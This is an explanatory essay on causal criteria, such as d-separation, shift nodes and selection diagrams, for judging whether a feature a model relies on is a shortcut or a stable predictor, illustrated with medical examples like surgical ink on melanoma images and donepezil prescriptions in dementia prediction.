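# Causal criteria for deciding whether a correlated feature is a shortcut or a valid predictor

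## Why correlation alone cannot identify a shortcut

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label from any feature that correlates with the label in its training data. A *shortcut* is a feature the model uses even though its relation to the label will change after deployment. A *valid predictor* is a feature that remains informative about the label after deployment. The two can be indistinguishable during training because both correlate with the label and raise accuracy. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data were generated. Researchers often represent that knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

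In skin cancer diagnosis, clinicians often mark suspicious lesions with a violet surgical pen, so photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may contain ink more often than photographs of harmless moles do. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of how ink affects a classifier that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The investigators photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 malignant, with and without ink. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign lesions when the skin was bare and 58 when it was marked. Cropping out the ink reduced these false alarms to 3, fewer than on bare skin, so something else around the lesions may also have misled the classifier. Cropping also changes the framing, though, which might affect the results by itself.

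In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) inserted isolated artifacts into images and found that classifiers were especially sensitive to ink, rulers and coloured patches. They also found that classifiers trained on whole images outperformed those trained on the lesion alone. This may be because the surrounding skin is informative or because the rulers and ink are, and we cannot tell which from a benchmark score.

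The ink test shows that the classifier uses ink, but whether ink is a shortcut depends on how the clinic using the classifier marks lesions. Ink is decent evidence of melanoma if doctors mark only the lesions that worry them, because it reflects a trained person's opinion, but it is no evidence if staff mark every lesion. The training photographs contain no information about which practice the next clinic will follow.

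### One table, four stories

Call the label Y and the correlated feature on which someone needs a verdict, the *suspect feature*, Z. Suppose 1,000 cases fall out like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Z = 1 (present) | Z = 0 (absent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Y = 1** | 410 | 90 |
| **Y = 0** | 90 | 410 |

Y = 1 in 82% of cases where Z is present and in 18% of cases where it is absent. Any model would learn this correlation. But at least four different processes produce exactly these percentages, and they would produce different ones as soon as conditions changed.

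| Story | How the table arises | What changes later | P(Y=1 given Z=1) after the change | Share with Y=1 if someone sets Z=1 for the whole original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z causes Y | Half the cases have Z; Y=1 follows in 82% of them and 18% of the rest | Z falls from a half to a tenth of cases | 82% | 82% |
| Y causes Z | Half the cases have Y=1; Z appears in 82% of them and 18% of the rest | Y=1 falls from a half to a tenth of cases | 34% | 50% |
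| An unmeasured common cause U | Half the cases have U=1; Y and Z each match U 90% of the time, independently | U=1 falls from a half to a tenth of cases | 50% | 50% |
| Selection | Y and Z are unrelated coin flips; a case enters the data with probability 82% if they match, 18% if not | The model meets everyone, not just the selected cases | 50% | 50% |

Two variables can correlate because one causes the other. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples in its primer on causal graphs: smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. They can also correlate because they share a cause, called a *confounder*. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the Moon, whose phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. A third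 source is *selection*, where entry into the data depends on both variables. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and score will correlate in the data even if they are unrelated among films at large.

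More data of the same kind would only estimate the same percentages more precisely. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that with only two variables there is no informative conditional independence to test, so nothing in the data favours one causal direction over the other. Extra assumptions can identify the direction. One such assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. A pair of real-valued variables fits that form in at most one direction, except in special cases such as a linear function with Gaussian noise. But this is an assumption about the mechanism, and the method cannot find a direction when there is a confounder.

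The same ambiguity arises when explaining why a model failed. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the inputs have a visibly different distribution. The standard statistical fix is to reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is calibration. A changed relation between input and label can come from a changed mechanism, a changed confounder or a selection effect, and each needs a different fix.

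### What counts as a shortcut

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They list three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the distribution shifts, one whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and one that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input. The first definition goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Veitch and colleagues start from a looser idea, a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

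Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The reason was that the correlation did not generalise in 44% of papers, that it was irrelevant in 36%, that it was harmful in 28%, and that a human would not use the feature in 18%. A paper could count under more than one reason. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics.

The same feature can be spurious under one of these definitions and valid under the other. In the Moon example, night-time brightness predicts the tide, but lighting up the sky would not change the tide, so the correlation is spurious under the causal definition. Under the shift-based definition, brightness is a good predictor until something disrupts the correlation, such as floodlights installed next to the sensor. Similarly, flowers often appear beside insects in ImageNet, a large collection of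 labelled photographs. Bell and Wang cite a study that treats the flowers as spurious because they are not part of an insect. But the accuracy of a prediction based on flowers depends on whether insects continue to sit on them.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained only on causes of the label with models trained on every available feature, across 16 prediction tasks on tabular data. The models trained on all features were more accurate on every task, both in the original domain and in new ones, and the causal models lost at least as much accuracy when the domain changed. This counts against equating "non-causal" with "will not generalise". *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the non-causal features in those tasks were stable, while several of the causal ones had a relation to the label that shifted. If so, the experiment is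 evidence against the causal definition of a shortcut but little evidence against the shift-based one.

The two definitions agree in one situation, when deployment can disturb any variable except the label. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) notes that much of the earlier work made this assumption. Under it, the best stable predictor uses only the label's direct causes. Using only causes is therefore right if we are this pessimistic about deployment, but it is a poor fit for tasks where the label produces the input, such as recognising a disease from a photograph.

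The shift-based definition is the most useful of these for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it only works if the relevant shifts are specified, and Bell and Wang found that authors rarely specify them. No predictor generalises to every conceivable distribution, so if the definition required that, every correlation would be spurious. An *environment* is one setting in which data arise, such as a hospital, a website or a year. The *shift family* is the set of distributions that may occur in deployment, defined by which mechanisms may change and which stay fixed. A conditional distribution is *stable* if it is the same in every environment of that family.

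Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) define a spurious feature formally in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Let Y be the label, Z a feature, and C the part of the input that properly bears on Y. Then Z is spurious if Z and Y are dependent given C in training but independent given C in deployment. This means Z adds information about Y beyond what C provides in training, but not in deployment.

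The paper's own application shows that a shortcut is much easier to identify when the shift is explicit. The task is to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms only compare values, so stretching the values without changing their order does not change the algorithms' behaviour. But the stretching reduced the predictor's R², the share of variance it explained, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 before and after.

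This choice makes the verdict depend on both the feature and the shift family. Ink can therefore be a valid predictor for a model used only in a clinic with fixed marking habits, and a shortcut for the same model when it is sold across Europe. A stable feature may still be one that nobody should use, because using it would be unfair or harmful, but that is a separate objection from calling it a shortcut.

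### Reading a causal graph

An arrow A → B, as in smoking → lung cancer, means that forcing A to different values while holding everything else fixed changes the chances of B. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect. Paths through a graph are built from three patterns. For each pattern, we need to know whether its ends correlate before and after *conditioning* on the middle variable (looking only at cases where that variable has a given value).

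| Pattern | Example | Ends correlated? | After conditioning on the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → M → B (M is a *mediator*) | disease → look of the skin → photograph | Yes | No |
| Fork: A ← M → B (M is a confounder) | tide ← Moon's phase → night brightness | Yes | No |
| Collider: A → M ← B | genre → number of reviews ← film's quality | No | Yes |

Selecting data based on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a correlation between them. For example, genre and quality may be unrelated among all films, but if both affect how many reviews a film gets, they can be correlated in a dataset that includes only films with many reviews.

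The general rule, *d-separation*, extends this to longer paths. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. Otherwise, the path is open. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set. Inferring a missing arrow in the graph from an independence in the data requires a further assumption, faithfulness, which excludes effects that cancel exactly.

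Suppose the causal graph is Y ← U → Z → X, where X is the input and Y is the label. When no variable is held fixed, the path is open, so the input predicts the label although neither affects the other. Conditioning on Z blocks the path. Veitch and colleagues trace a common failure to this pattern, in which part of the input acts as a stand-in for Z, and Z happens to predict Y.

Observation and intervention are different operations on a graph. P(Y | Z=1) is the distribution of Y among cases where Z is observed to be 1. P(Y | do(Z=1)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets Z to 1, which deletes every arrow into Z and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with the correlation between storks and births. Counting storks may help predict the birth rate, but we should not expect importing storks to raise it. The ink experiment was also an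 intervention, because the investigators drew on the skin regardless of how the lesion looked, which removed the usual arrow from suspicious appearance to ink.

The last tool is *factorisation*. A distribution that follows a graph splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(smoking, cancer, weight loss) = P(smoking) · P(cancer | smoking) · P(weight loss | cancer)

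Each factor is a *mechanism*, and the working assumption is that mechanisms can change separately. As Schölkopf and colleagues put it, the process that turns a cause into an effect contains no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery plausibly stays the same across species while the genomes differ. The assumption is less secure for human habits, since a clinic that starts seeing more melanoma may well start marking lesions differently.

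To record which mechanisms may change, add a *shift node* D, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. Where the arrow lands makes all the difference. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) works through the case in which D affects only the causes of the label. Using smoking as the cause and weight loss as the effect:

P(smoking, cancer, weight loss | D) = P(smoking | D) · P(cancer | smoking) · P(weight loss | cancer)

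The probability of cancer given smoking and weight loss is this product divided by its sum over cancer and no cancer. The factor P(smoking | D) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. None of the remaining factors depends on D, so the prediction rule is stable, including its use of weight loss, even though weight loss does not cause cancer.

Butler and colleagues imagine a wider screening programme that catches cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. D now points at weight loss, so the last factor becomes P(weight loss | cancer, D), which does not cancel. D-separation gives the same answer without algebra. Weight loss is a collider on the path D → weight loss ← cancer, and the model conditions on it by taking it as an input, so the path is open. The correlation in the old data was the same in both cases.

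### Which way the task runs

Schölkopf and colleagues also pointed out that prediction does not have to follow the direction of causation. In a *causal-direction task*, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from a product review's text how many readers will vote it "helpful", since readers vote after seeing the text. In an *anti-causal task*, the label causes the input. When someone writes a 7, the intention to write that digit produces the image, and a classifier must recover the intended digit from the image. Veitch and colleagues also treat predicting a film review's star rating from its text as anti-causal, since the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the words. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that its line of research began as a search for causal inputs but kept turning up classifiers that predict causes from effects.

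Direction determines what ought to stay put. If X causes Y and nothing confounds them, P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and a change in the mix of inputs leaves it alone. (A fitted model can still get worse, because it may have favoured a simple function that is accurate only where the training inputs were dense.) If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the quantity the model needs moves whenever the label becomes rarer or more common:

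P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

This explains the 34% in the table of stories. The feature still appeared in 82% of positive cases and 18% of negative ones, but positives had fallen to a tenth of the total, so the share of cases with the feature that were positive was 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.162), or about 0.34. Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily correct for this by keeping P(X | Y) and substituting the new P(Y).

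Diagnosing melanoma from a photograph is at least roughly anti-causal, because the disease produces the appearance, though a full causal graph would also include the biopsy and each clinic's marking habits. Butler and colleagues note that medical prediction can be anti-causal only for diagnosis, not for prognosis, because dementia two years from now cannot have caused today's blood test. Causal direction also affects which correction to use. Veitch and colleagues show that a training penalty suited to one causal structure can fail, or discard useful information, when applied to another.

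Butler and colleagues organise the design of a whole predictive model into four stages, running from framing the problem through causal description and feasibility to deployment, and they expect people to loop back. For a single suspect feature, the work goes in this order:

1. Fix the label Y, the input X and the place of use. Name the suspect feature Z and confirm that the model uses it, ideally by changing Z and nothing else.
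2. State the shift family: which mechanisms may differ in deployment and which will not.
3. Draw the graph, including unmeasured common causes, selection and the shift node D. Settle whether the task is causal-direction or anti-causal.
4. Read off whether the information Z carries about Y is stable across that family.
5. Work out whether some part of the input mixes real signal with the effect of Z, so that removing one would damage the other.
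6. If Z is unstable, decide whether the expected shift is large enough to justify giving it up.
7. Choose the invariance condition that matches the graph, and train the model to meet it.
8. Test the graph against data and the corrected model against shifted data, and check that valid signal is still there.

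## Stating which shifts the deployment will bring

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the shift family, so someone has to write it down. This requires finding out how the training data were produced and how the new site works, then listing what could differ between them.

Butler and colleagues sort the differences that arise in healthcare into three loose groups: changes in the patients, changes in how institutions select, treat and measure them, and changes in what the clinical terms mean. Splitting the second group into selection, treatment and measurement gives five things to check.

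| What may differ | Example | Where the arrow from the shift node D goes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The new site's patients are older, or more of them have the disease | Age, or the disease |
| Selection into the data | A specialist hospital admits only severe cases, a community hospital admits more freely | A selection variable S |
| Measurement | One clinic weighs its patients, another asks them their weight | The recorded weight, not the true one |
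| Treatment or testing policy | Doctors order the same blood test at different stages | The treatment or the test order |
| Label definition | The official criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction | The label Y |

Test-ordering policies are easy to overlook because they do not look like medical information. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) cites a model that predicted three-year mortality from one hospital's records. For 68% of the laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more predictive than the result. Hospitals and doctors differ in when they order tests, so a model that relies on timing may fail elsewhere.

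Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend establishing before modelling who the subjects were, how the study chose them, which scanners recorded them, and who annotated the images under what policy. In one of their examples, a team trains a model to outline brain tumours on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then deploys it on conventional hospital scanners. The image quality differs, and so does the age distribution, which affects brain size and the mix of tumours. D therefore needs one arrow to image quality and another to age. It needs a third, to the outlines, if the hospital's radiologists draw them differently from the research team, because the model learns to copy the outlines of whoever labelled its data.

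### From the list to a test

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal graph with shift nodes a *selection diagram*. Even a suspected difference between environments gets an arrow, so each missing arrow is an assumption that a mechanism is the same in both environments, and that assumption should be defensible. If every possible arrow were added as a precaution, the environments would have no mechanism in common, and nothing learned in one would carry over to the other.

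The arrows define the shift family, and the mechanisms D points to may change by any amount.

Let W be the set of features a predictor uses. The predictor is stable if Y is independent of D given W:

P(Y | W, D) = P(Y | W)

For d-separation, W must block every path between D and Y in the graph. If there is an arrow from D directly to Y, as there is when the label's definition changes, no choice of W can block that path.

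Selection needs extra care because any analysis of data that include only cases with S = 1 conditions on S, whether or not S is a feature. Butler and colleagues describe a model that uses severe asthma to predict hospital readmission for heart failure. The two diseases are unrelated in the general population, but either can get a patient admitted. In a hospital with strict admission rules, patients admitted without asthma must have had worse heart failure, so asthma looks protective. Admission (S) is a collider, and D points at it because admission rules differ between hospitals. The path D → S ← heart failure → readmission is therefore open even for a model that leaves asthma out. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each training case by one over its probability of admission, which requires data on patients who were not admitted.

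### The dementia example

Butler and colleagues also consider a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years (Y). It has two features. One is whether the patient has a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease (Z). The other is p-tau217, a biomarker of the disease (B). Both reflect neurodegeneration, which the dataset does not record (U). Some clinics prescribe only once symptoms are advanced, while others prescribe at the first signs, so D points at Z:

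D → Z ← U → Y, and U → B

Suppose the model uses only the biomarker, so W = {B}. The only path from D to Y goes through the collider Z, and the model does not condition on Z or any of its descendants. The path is therefore blocked, and the predictor is stable.

Adding the prescription, Z, gives W = {Z, B}. Z is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. Conditioning on U would block the path again, but nobody has measured U, and B is only an imperfect indicator of it. The predictor is therefore unstable. A predictor that uses Z alone is unstable for the same reason.

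A made-up example shows the size of the problem. Suppose half the patients at each clinic have advanced neurodegeneration. Of these, 70% later develop severe dementia, compared with 10% of the rest. The biomarker is positive in 90% of advanced cases and 20% of the others. The late-prescribing clinic gives donepezil to 80% of advanced cases and 10% of the others. The early-prescribing clinic gives it to 90% of advanced cases and 80% of the others.

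| Patients | Severe in two years, late-prescribing clinic | Severe in two years, early-prescribing clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker positive | 59% | 59% |
| Prescribed donepezil | 63% | 42% |
| Prescribed, biomarker positive | 68% | 60% |
| Prescribed, biomarker negative | 40% | 17% |

A model trained at the late-prescribing clinic would overestimate risk for patients on donepezil at the other clinic, even if it also had the biomarker as an input.

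The prescription becomes a valid predictor if the prescribing policy is fixed, either because a national guideline makes every clinic prescribe late or because the model will only ever run at the late-prescribing clinic, which has no plans to change. The arrow D → Z then disappears, and no path connects D to Y. Dropping the prescription would waste information, because among biomarker-positive patients at the late-prescribing clinic, 68% of those with a prescription become severe, compared with 40% of those without.

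The biomarker passes only because the graph has no arrow D → U and no arrow Z → Y. Butler and colleagues consider a model developed on research data and deployed in ordinary clinics, and the two groups of patients may well differ in how advanced their disease is, which would add D → U. If only a fifth of the new patients had advanced disease, the share of biomarker-positive patients who become severe would fall from 59% to 42%. If donepezil delayed severe dementia, which would add Z → Y, the path D → Z → Y would be open whenever the model excluded Z, and D → Z ← U → Y would be open whenever it included Z, so no set of these features would pass.

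Butler and colleagues mainly recommend dropping the prescription. If data from the deployment clinic are available in advance, developers can instead keep the prescription and reweight the training data to match the new policy.

### One statistical pattern can have several causes

Machine-learning researchers often classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) itself changes. These categories describe how the data change, but they aren't enough to decide whether a feature is a shortcut or a valid predictor.

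Suppose an analyst finds that 42% of donepezil patients at a new clinic become severe, compared with 63% in the training data. This is a concept shift with respect to the prescription. It could result from early prescribing, as in the table, or from late prescribing at a clinic where only about 12% of patients have advanced disease. In the first case, a model that uses only the biomarker works as well as before. In the second, the share of biomarker-positive patients who become severe drops from 59% to 33%, so that model needs recalibrating too. Here the analyst could distinguish the two cases by counting prescriptions, since 85% of patients would have one in the first case and 19% in the second, but often no such clue exists.

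Castro and colleagues proposed naming imaging shifts after the mechanisms that cause them. They treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which lets them separate changes in the patients from changes in the equipment.

| Name | What changes | Rough statistical equivalent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The patients' anatomy, in a causal-direction task | Covariate shift | Often none, if the training data cover the new cases |
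| Annotation shift | How people label a given image | Concept shift | Recalibrate the labels or redo some of them |
| Prevalence shift | How common each label is, in an anti-causal task | Label shift | Reweight to the new base rate |
| Manifestation shift | How the disease shows in the anatomy | Conditional shift | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition shift | How the scanner turns anatomy into an image | Domain shift | Align and normalise the images, or harmonise them in some other way |

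*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, protocols and patient populations as sources of covariate shift, in which P(Y | X) is stable by definition. That assumption is reasonable for a change of population in a causal-direction task, but doubtful for a change of scanner, because the same pixel values may correspond to different anatomy.

Pearl and Bareinboim found the same ambiguity when generalising from experiments. They call a causal effect *transportable* if it can be worked out for a new population from the original study plus observations, but no experiments, in the new population. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y at each age A, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer for New York is a reweighted average:

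P_NY(Y | do(T)) = Σₐ P_LA(Y | do(T), A = a) · P_NY(A = a)

Suppose the investigators recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency correlates with age but does not itself affect the outcome, and its distribution differs between the cities. If the age distributions match and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would be a mistake. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the investigators need knowledge of the two cities to decide whether D points at proficiency or at age. A stable predictor is the simplest kind of transport, in which a relation carries over without adjustment.

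A single hidden cause can produce all the statistical shifts at once. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider an unmeasured U that affects both X and Y and whose distribution differs between environments. P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can then all change, although every mechanism other than U's own stays the same. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a measured variable related to U improved predictions further. Both changes gave the model more information about U, whereas someone who saw only "concept shift" might have removed features. Reddy and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Nastl and Hardt's result that models with all the features beat models with only the causal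 ones.

### When dropping features is not enough

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give a small example in which no useful set of features passes the test. A model diagnoses lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (Z). Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (U), which the records leave out, raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. That prescribing policy varies between hospitals:

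D → Z ← U → Y → C, and Z → C

Conditioning on aspirin opens the path D → Z ← U → Y, and so does conditioning on chest pain, because pain is downstream of aspirin. The only stable feature set is the empty one, which means predicting the same base rate for every patient.

The simplest solution is to record the missing variable. If the hospital noted who smokes, a model using smoking, aspirin and pain together would be stable. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known example. A model trained on hospitalised pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death, because the hospital tended to send patients with asthma directly to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before any such care had begun, so it would have wrongly rated asthma patients as low-risk. If the data had included intensive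 care, a model could have used it to make predictions that did not depend on the admission policy.

If the missing variable is unavailable, the 2022 framework by Subbaswamy and colleagues offers two further options. It sorts stable distributions into three levels by how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow from the graph.

At level 1, the conditional level, the model predicts Y from P(Y | W), where W is a subset of the features. This is ordinary feature selection. The training data is enough to estimate P(Y | W), but selecting features may discard much stable information along with the unstable arrow, and in the aspirin example it discards everything.

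**Level 2, interventional.** Predict from P(Y | C, do(Z)), treating each patient's aspirin use as if someone had set it to the value in the record. Nobody actually intervenes; it is a calculation. Start with the factorisation of the whole graph:

P(U) · P(Y | U) · P(Z | U, D) · P(C | Y, Z)

The third factor is the prescribing policy, and it is the only one that contains D. Delete it and sum over U, which leaves

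P(Y | C, do(Z)) ∝ P(Y) · P(C | Y, Z)

Both remaining factors are stable and can be estimated without any record of smoking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients not taking aspirin, chest pain occurs in 80% of those with cancer and 20% of those without. Among patients taking aspirin, the figures are 50% and 5%. The probability that a patient in pain has cancer is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, without aspirin and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%, with it. The model still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer as a hint that the patient smokes.

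Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this graph with linear equations and varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Outside the range of the training environments, the error of an ordinary regression grew quickly, but the errors of the base-rate model and the interventional model did not. The interventional model had a lower error than the base-rate model. Close to the training environments, though, the ordinary regression was the best of the three.

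The results on real data were less clear. The task was to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather in a season missing from the training data, using a causal graph that the researchers had guessed. The interventional model had the lowest error in three of eight tests. In another, it did worse than ordinary regression, with a mean squared error of 54.8 against 47.7. The guessed graph may be wrong, and the seasons may not differ enough for stability to improve predictions.

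**Level 3 uses counterfactuals.** Suppose all hospitals prescribe aspirin to smokers in the same way but differ in whether they stop it once a patient develops cancer. Then only the arrow from cancer (Y) to aspirin (Z) is unstable. Level 2 would also delete the stable arrow from smoking to aspirin. Level 3 instead uses Z(Y=0), the aspirin the patient would have been taking without cancer, which keeps the information about smoking and removes the effect of cancer.

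The higher levels need stronger assumptions. Unmeasured confounders can make a level 2 distribution impossible to compute from the training data. Level 3 usually also needs assumptions about the equations behind the arrows, and even experiments cannot check some counterfactuals. Any stable distribution at one level can be rewritten as one at the level above. So failing to find a stable distribution at level 1 does not rule out finding one at a higher level, but a proof that none exists at level 3 would rule them out at every level.

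Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the levels using records of 278,947 emergency-department visits, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. The unstable arrow ran from sepsis to whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. They simulated 100 ordering policies by reweighting real patients. The level 1 model ignored both the order and the test result, the level 2 model treated the order as an intervention, and the level 3 model was trained against the worst ordering policy the algorithm could find.

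All three beat an unconstrained model once the relation between sepsis and testing had changed enough. Level 3 had the best worst-case squared error, but it was only slightly better than level 2's, and level 2 did better when doctors were more likely to test patients with sepsis. Level 3 did worse than level 2 on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Level 2 looks like the better choice on these data, though the simulation covered only one kind of shift and the researchers had drawn the graph themselves.

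### When the shifts are unknown

Developers often don't know everything that will change, and sometimes they don't know the graph either. They can start by running the test under each plausible placement of D and checking whether the verdict changes. In the dementia example, both the prescription and the biomarker fail the test if the mix of patients may differ, but only the prescription fails if the prescribing policy may differ. Developers of a biomarker-only model can therefore ask clinics how advanced their patients' disease is, without asking about prescribing.

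If the graph is uncertain, algorithms can narrow it down by testing which variables are independent of which, but usually several graphs fit the data equally well. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. The first is to find a stable predictor for each candidate graph. This gives a set of models that might be stable, and choosing among them requires data from a new environment. The second is to look for one predictor that is stable in every candidate graph. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) takes this kind of approach and learns a partial graph from data, whereas earlier graph-based methods needed the full graph.

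Someone with data from several environments can also skip the graph and search for relations that hold in all of them. The 2019 paper on the hierarchy did this for bike rentals and selected humidity and wind speed. Across new seasons, the mean squared error of a model using only those two features varied over a range of 35, compared with 105 for a model using all the weather features. The two-feature model's average error was somewhat higher.

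The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows which shifts it protects against. A relation that held at ten hospitals may have held only because all ten used the same brand of scanner. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that such methods can guarantee good worst-case performance at new hospitals that resemble a mixture of the training hospitals, but not stability under a specified change, such as a new scanner. *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning* points out that it is unclear which of the many such methods, if any, should work for any particular real-world shift.

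## Finding the feature's place in the causal graph

The stability test needs a causal graph, and the first step is to determine how the suspect feature Z connects to the label Y. Z may be a cause of Y, an effect of Y, or a link in a causal chain that leads into or out of Y. The two may also be related only through a common cause or through how cases were selected for the data. In each of these roles, Z's correlation with Y holds under some shifts and fails under others.

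Castro and colleagues give a simple test for the direction between an image and its annotation. The image is a cause of the annotation if editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. The same test works for any feature Z and target Y, by asking whether changing Z would have changed Y and whether changing Y would have changed Z. If the answer to both is no, a common cause or a selection effect may explain the correlation.

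Whether a prediction task is causal or anti-causal depends on who made the labels and how. Editing a photograph of a mole does not change what a pathology lab finds in the tissue, so predicting the lab result from the photograph is anti-causal. But if the label is "suspicious", written by a doctor after looking at the mole, predicting it is causal. Castro and colleagues warn that predicting labels taken from radiology reports can be either, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

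### A cause of the label

Take smoking as Z and lung cancer as Y, and suppose people at the new site smoke more:

D → Z → Y

Z is the middle of the chain from D to Y, so conditioning on it blocks the path, and P(Y | Z) is stable. P(Y | Z) stops being stable if D also points directly at Y, for example because cigarettes have become less carcinogenic, so the same smoking history now does less damage.

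Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the general principle behind this. As long as the label's own mechanism stays fixed, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes does not change, whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The word "all" is doing a lot of work there. Butler and colleagues point out that age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status confound the relation between smoking and lung cancer. If the records leave out occupation (U), the graph is:

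D → Z → Y, and Z ← U → Y

Conditioning on smoking still blocks D → Z → Y. But smoking is also a collider on D → Z ← U → Y, so conditioning on it opens that path, and a true cause can therefore fail the test.

In a hypothetical population, a fifth of people work with asbestos. Smoking raises their risk of lung cancer from 5% to 30%, and everyone else's from 1% to 10%. At the training site, 60% of asbestos workers and 20% of other people smoke, so 43% of smokers work with asbestos and 19% of smokers get lung cancer. At the new site, a workplace programme has cut smoking among asbestos workers to 10%, so only 11% of smokers work with asbestos. The risk for smokers as a group is therefore 12%, even though smoking is equally dangerous to any particular person at both sites.

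Recording occupation would solve this, because conditioning on U blocks the second path. It is unnecessary if neither smoking habits nor the share of asbestos workers will change. In that case, the 19% is still the right prediction for a smoker, even though it exaggerates the effect of smoking.

### A common cause, and features that stand in for one

Age often affects both the image and the label, as in the earlier example of brain-tumour scans. Let Z be age and Y the tumour type according to the pathology lab:

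D → Z → Y → X, and Z → X

Suppose the new hospital's patients are older. A model that takes both the scan and the patient's age is stable, because conditioning on age blocks every path from D to Y. A model that takes only the scan is unstable, because it can only partly infer age from the brain's appearance, and its predictions still depend on the old hospital's mix of ages. Removing a confounder from the inputs to make a model stable can therefore make it unstable. Age is a cause of the label, so, like smoking, it becomes an unreliable predictor if the risk at a given age changes, or if age and the label share an unmeasured cause whose influence shifts.

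*No Fair Lunch* (2023) examines how patient attributes of this kind get into medical image datasets. According to the paper, a model benefits from using an attribute if any causal pathway links that attribute to the disease, the disease's appearance or the label. Even a perfect model of the training data would use the attribute, so better training on the same data will not remove the dependence.

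A feature that merely stands in for a common cause is more fragile. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, so the style of the image (its orientation, colouring and printed text) differs between departments. Pneumonia is also more common in some departments than in others, and the records do not say which department the patient visited. With style as Z and department as U:

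D → Z ← U → Y

This structure is the same as that of the donepezil prescription in the dementia example, with style as the collider. A model that uses style will fail when a department replaces its scanner. It will also fail if the mix of departments changes, because D then points at U and the path D → U → Y is open.

If the records did include the department, style would be redundant:

P(Y | U, Z) = P(Y | U)

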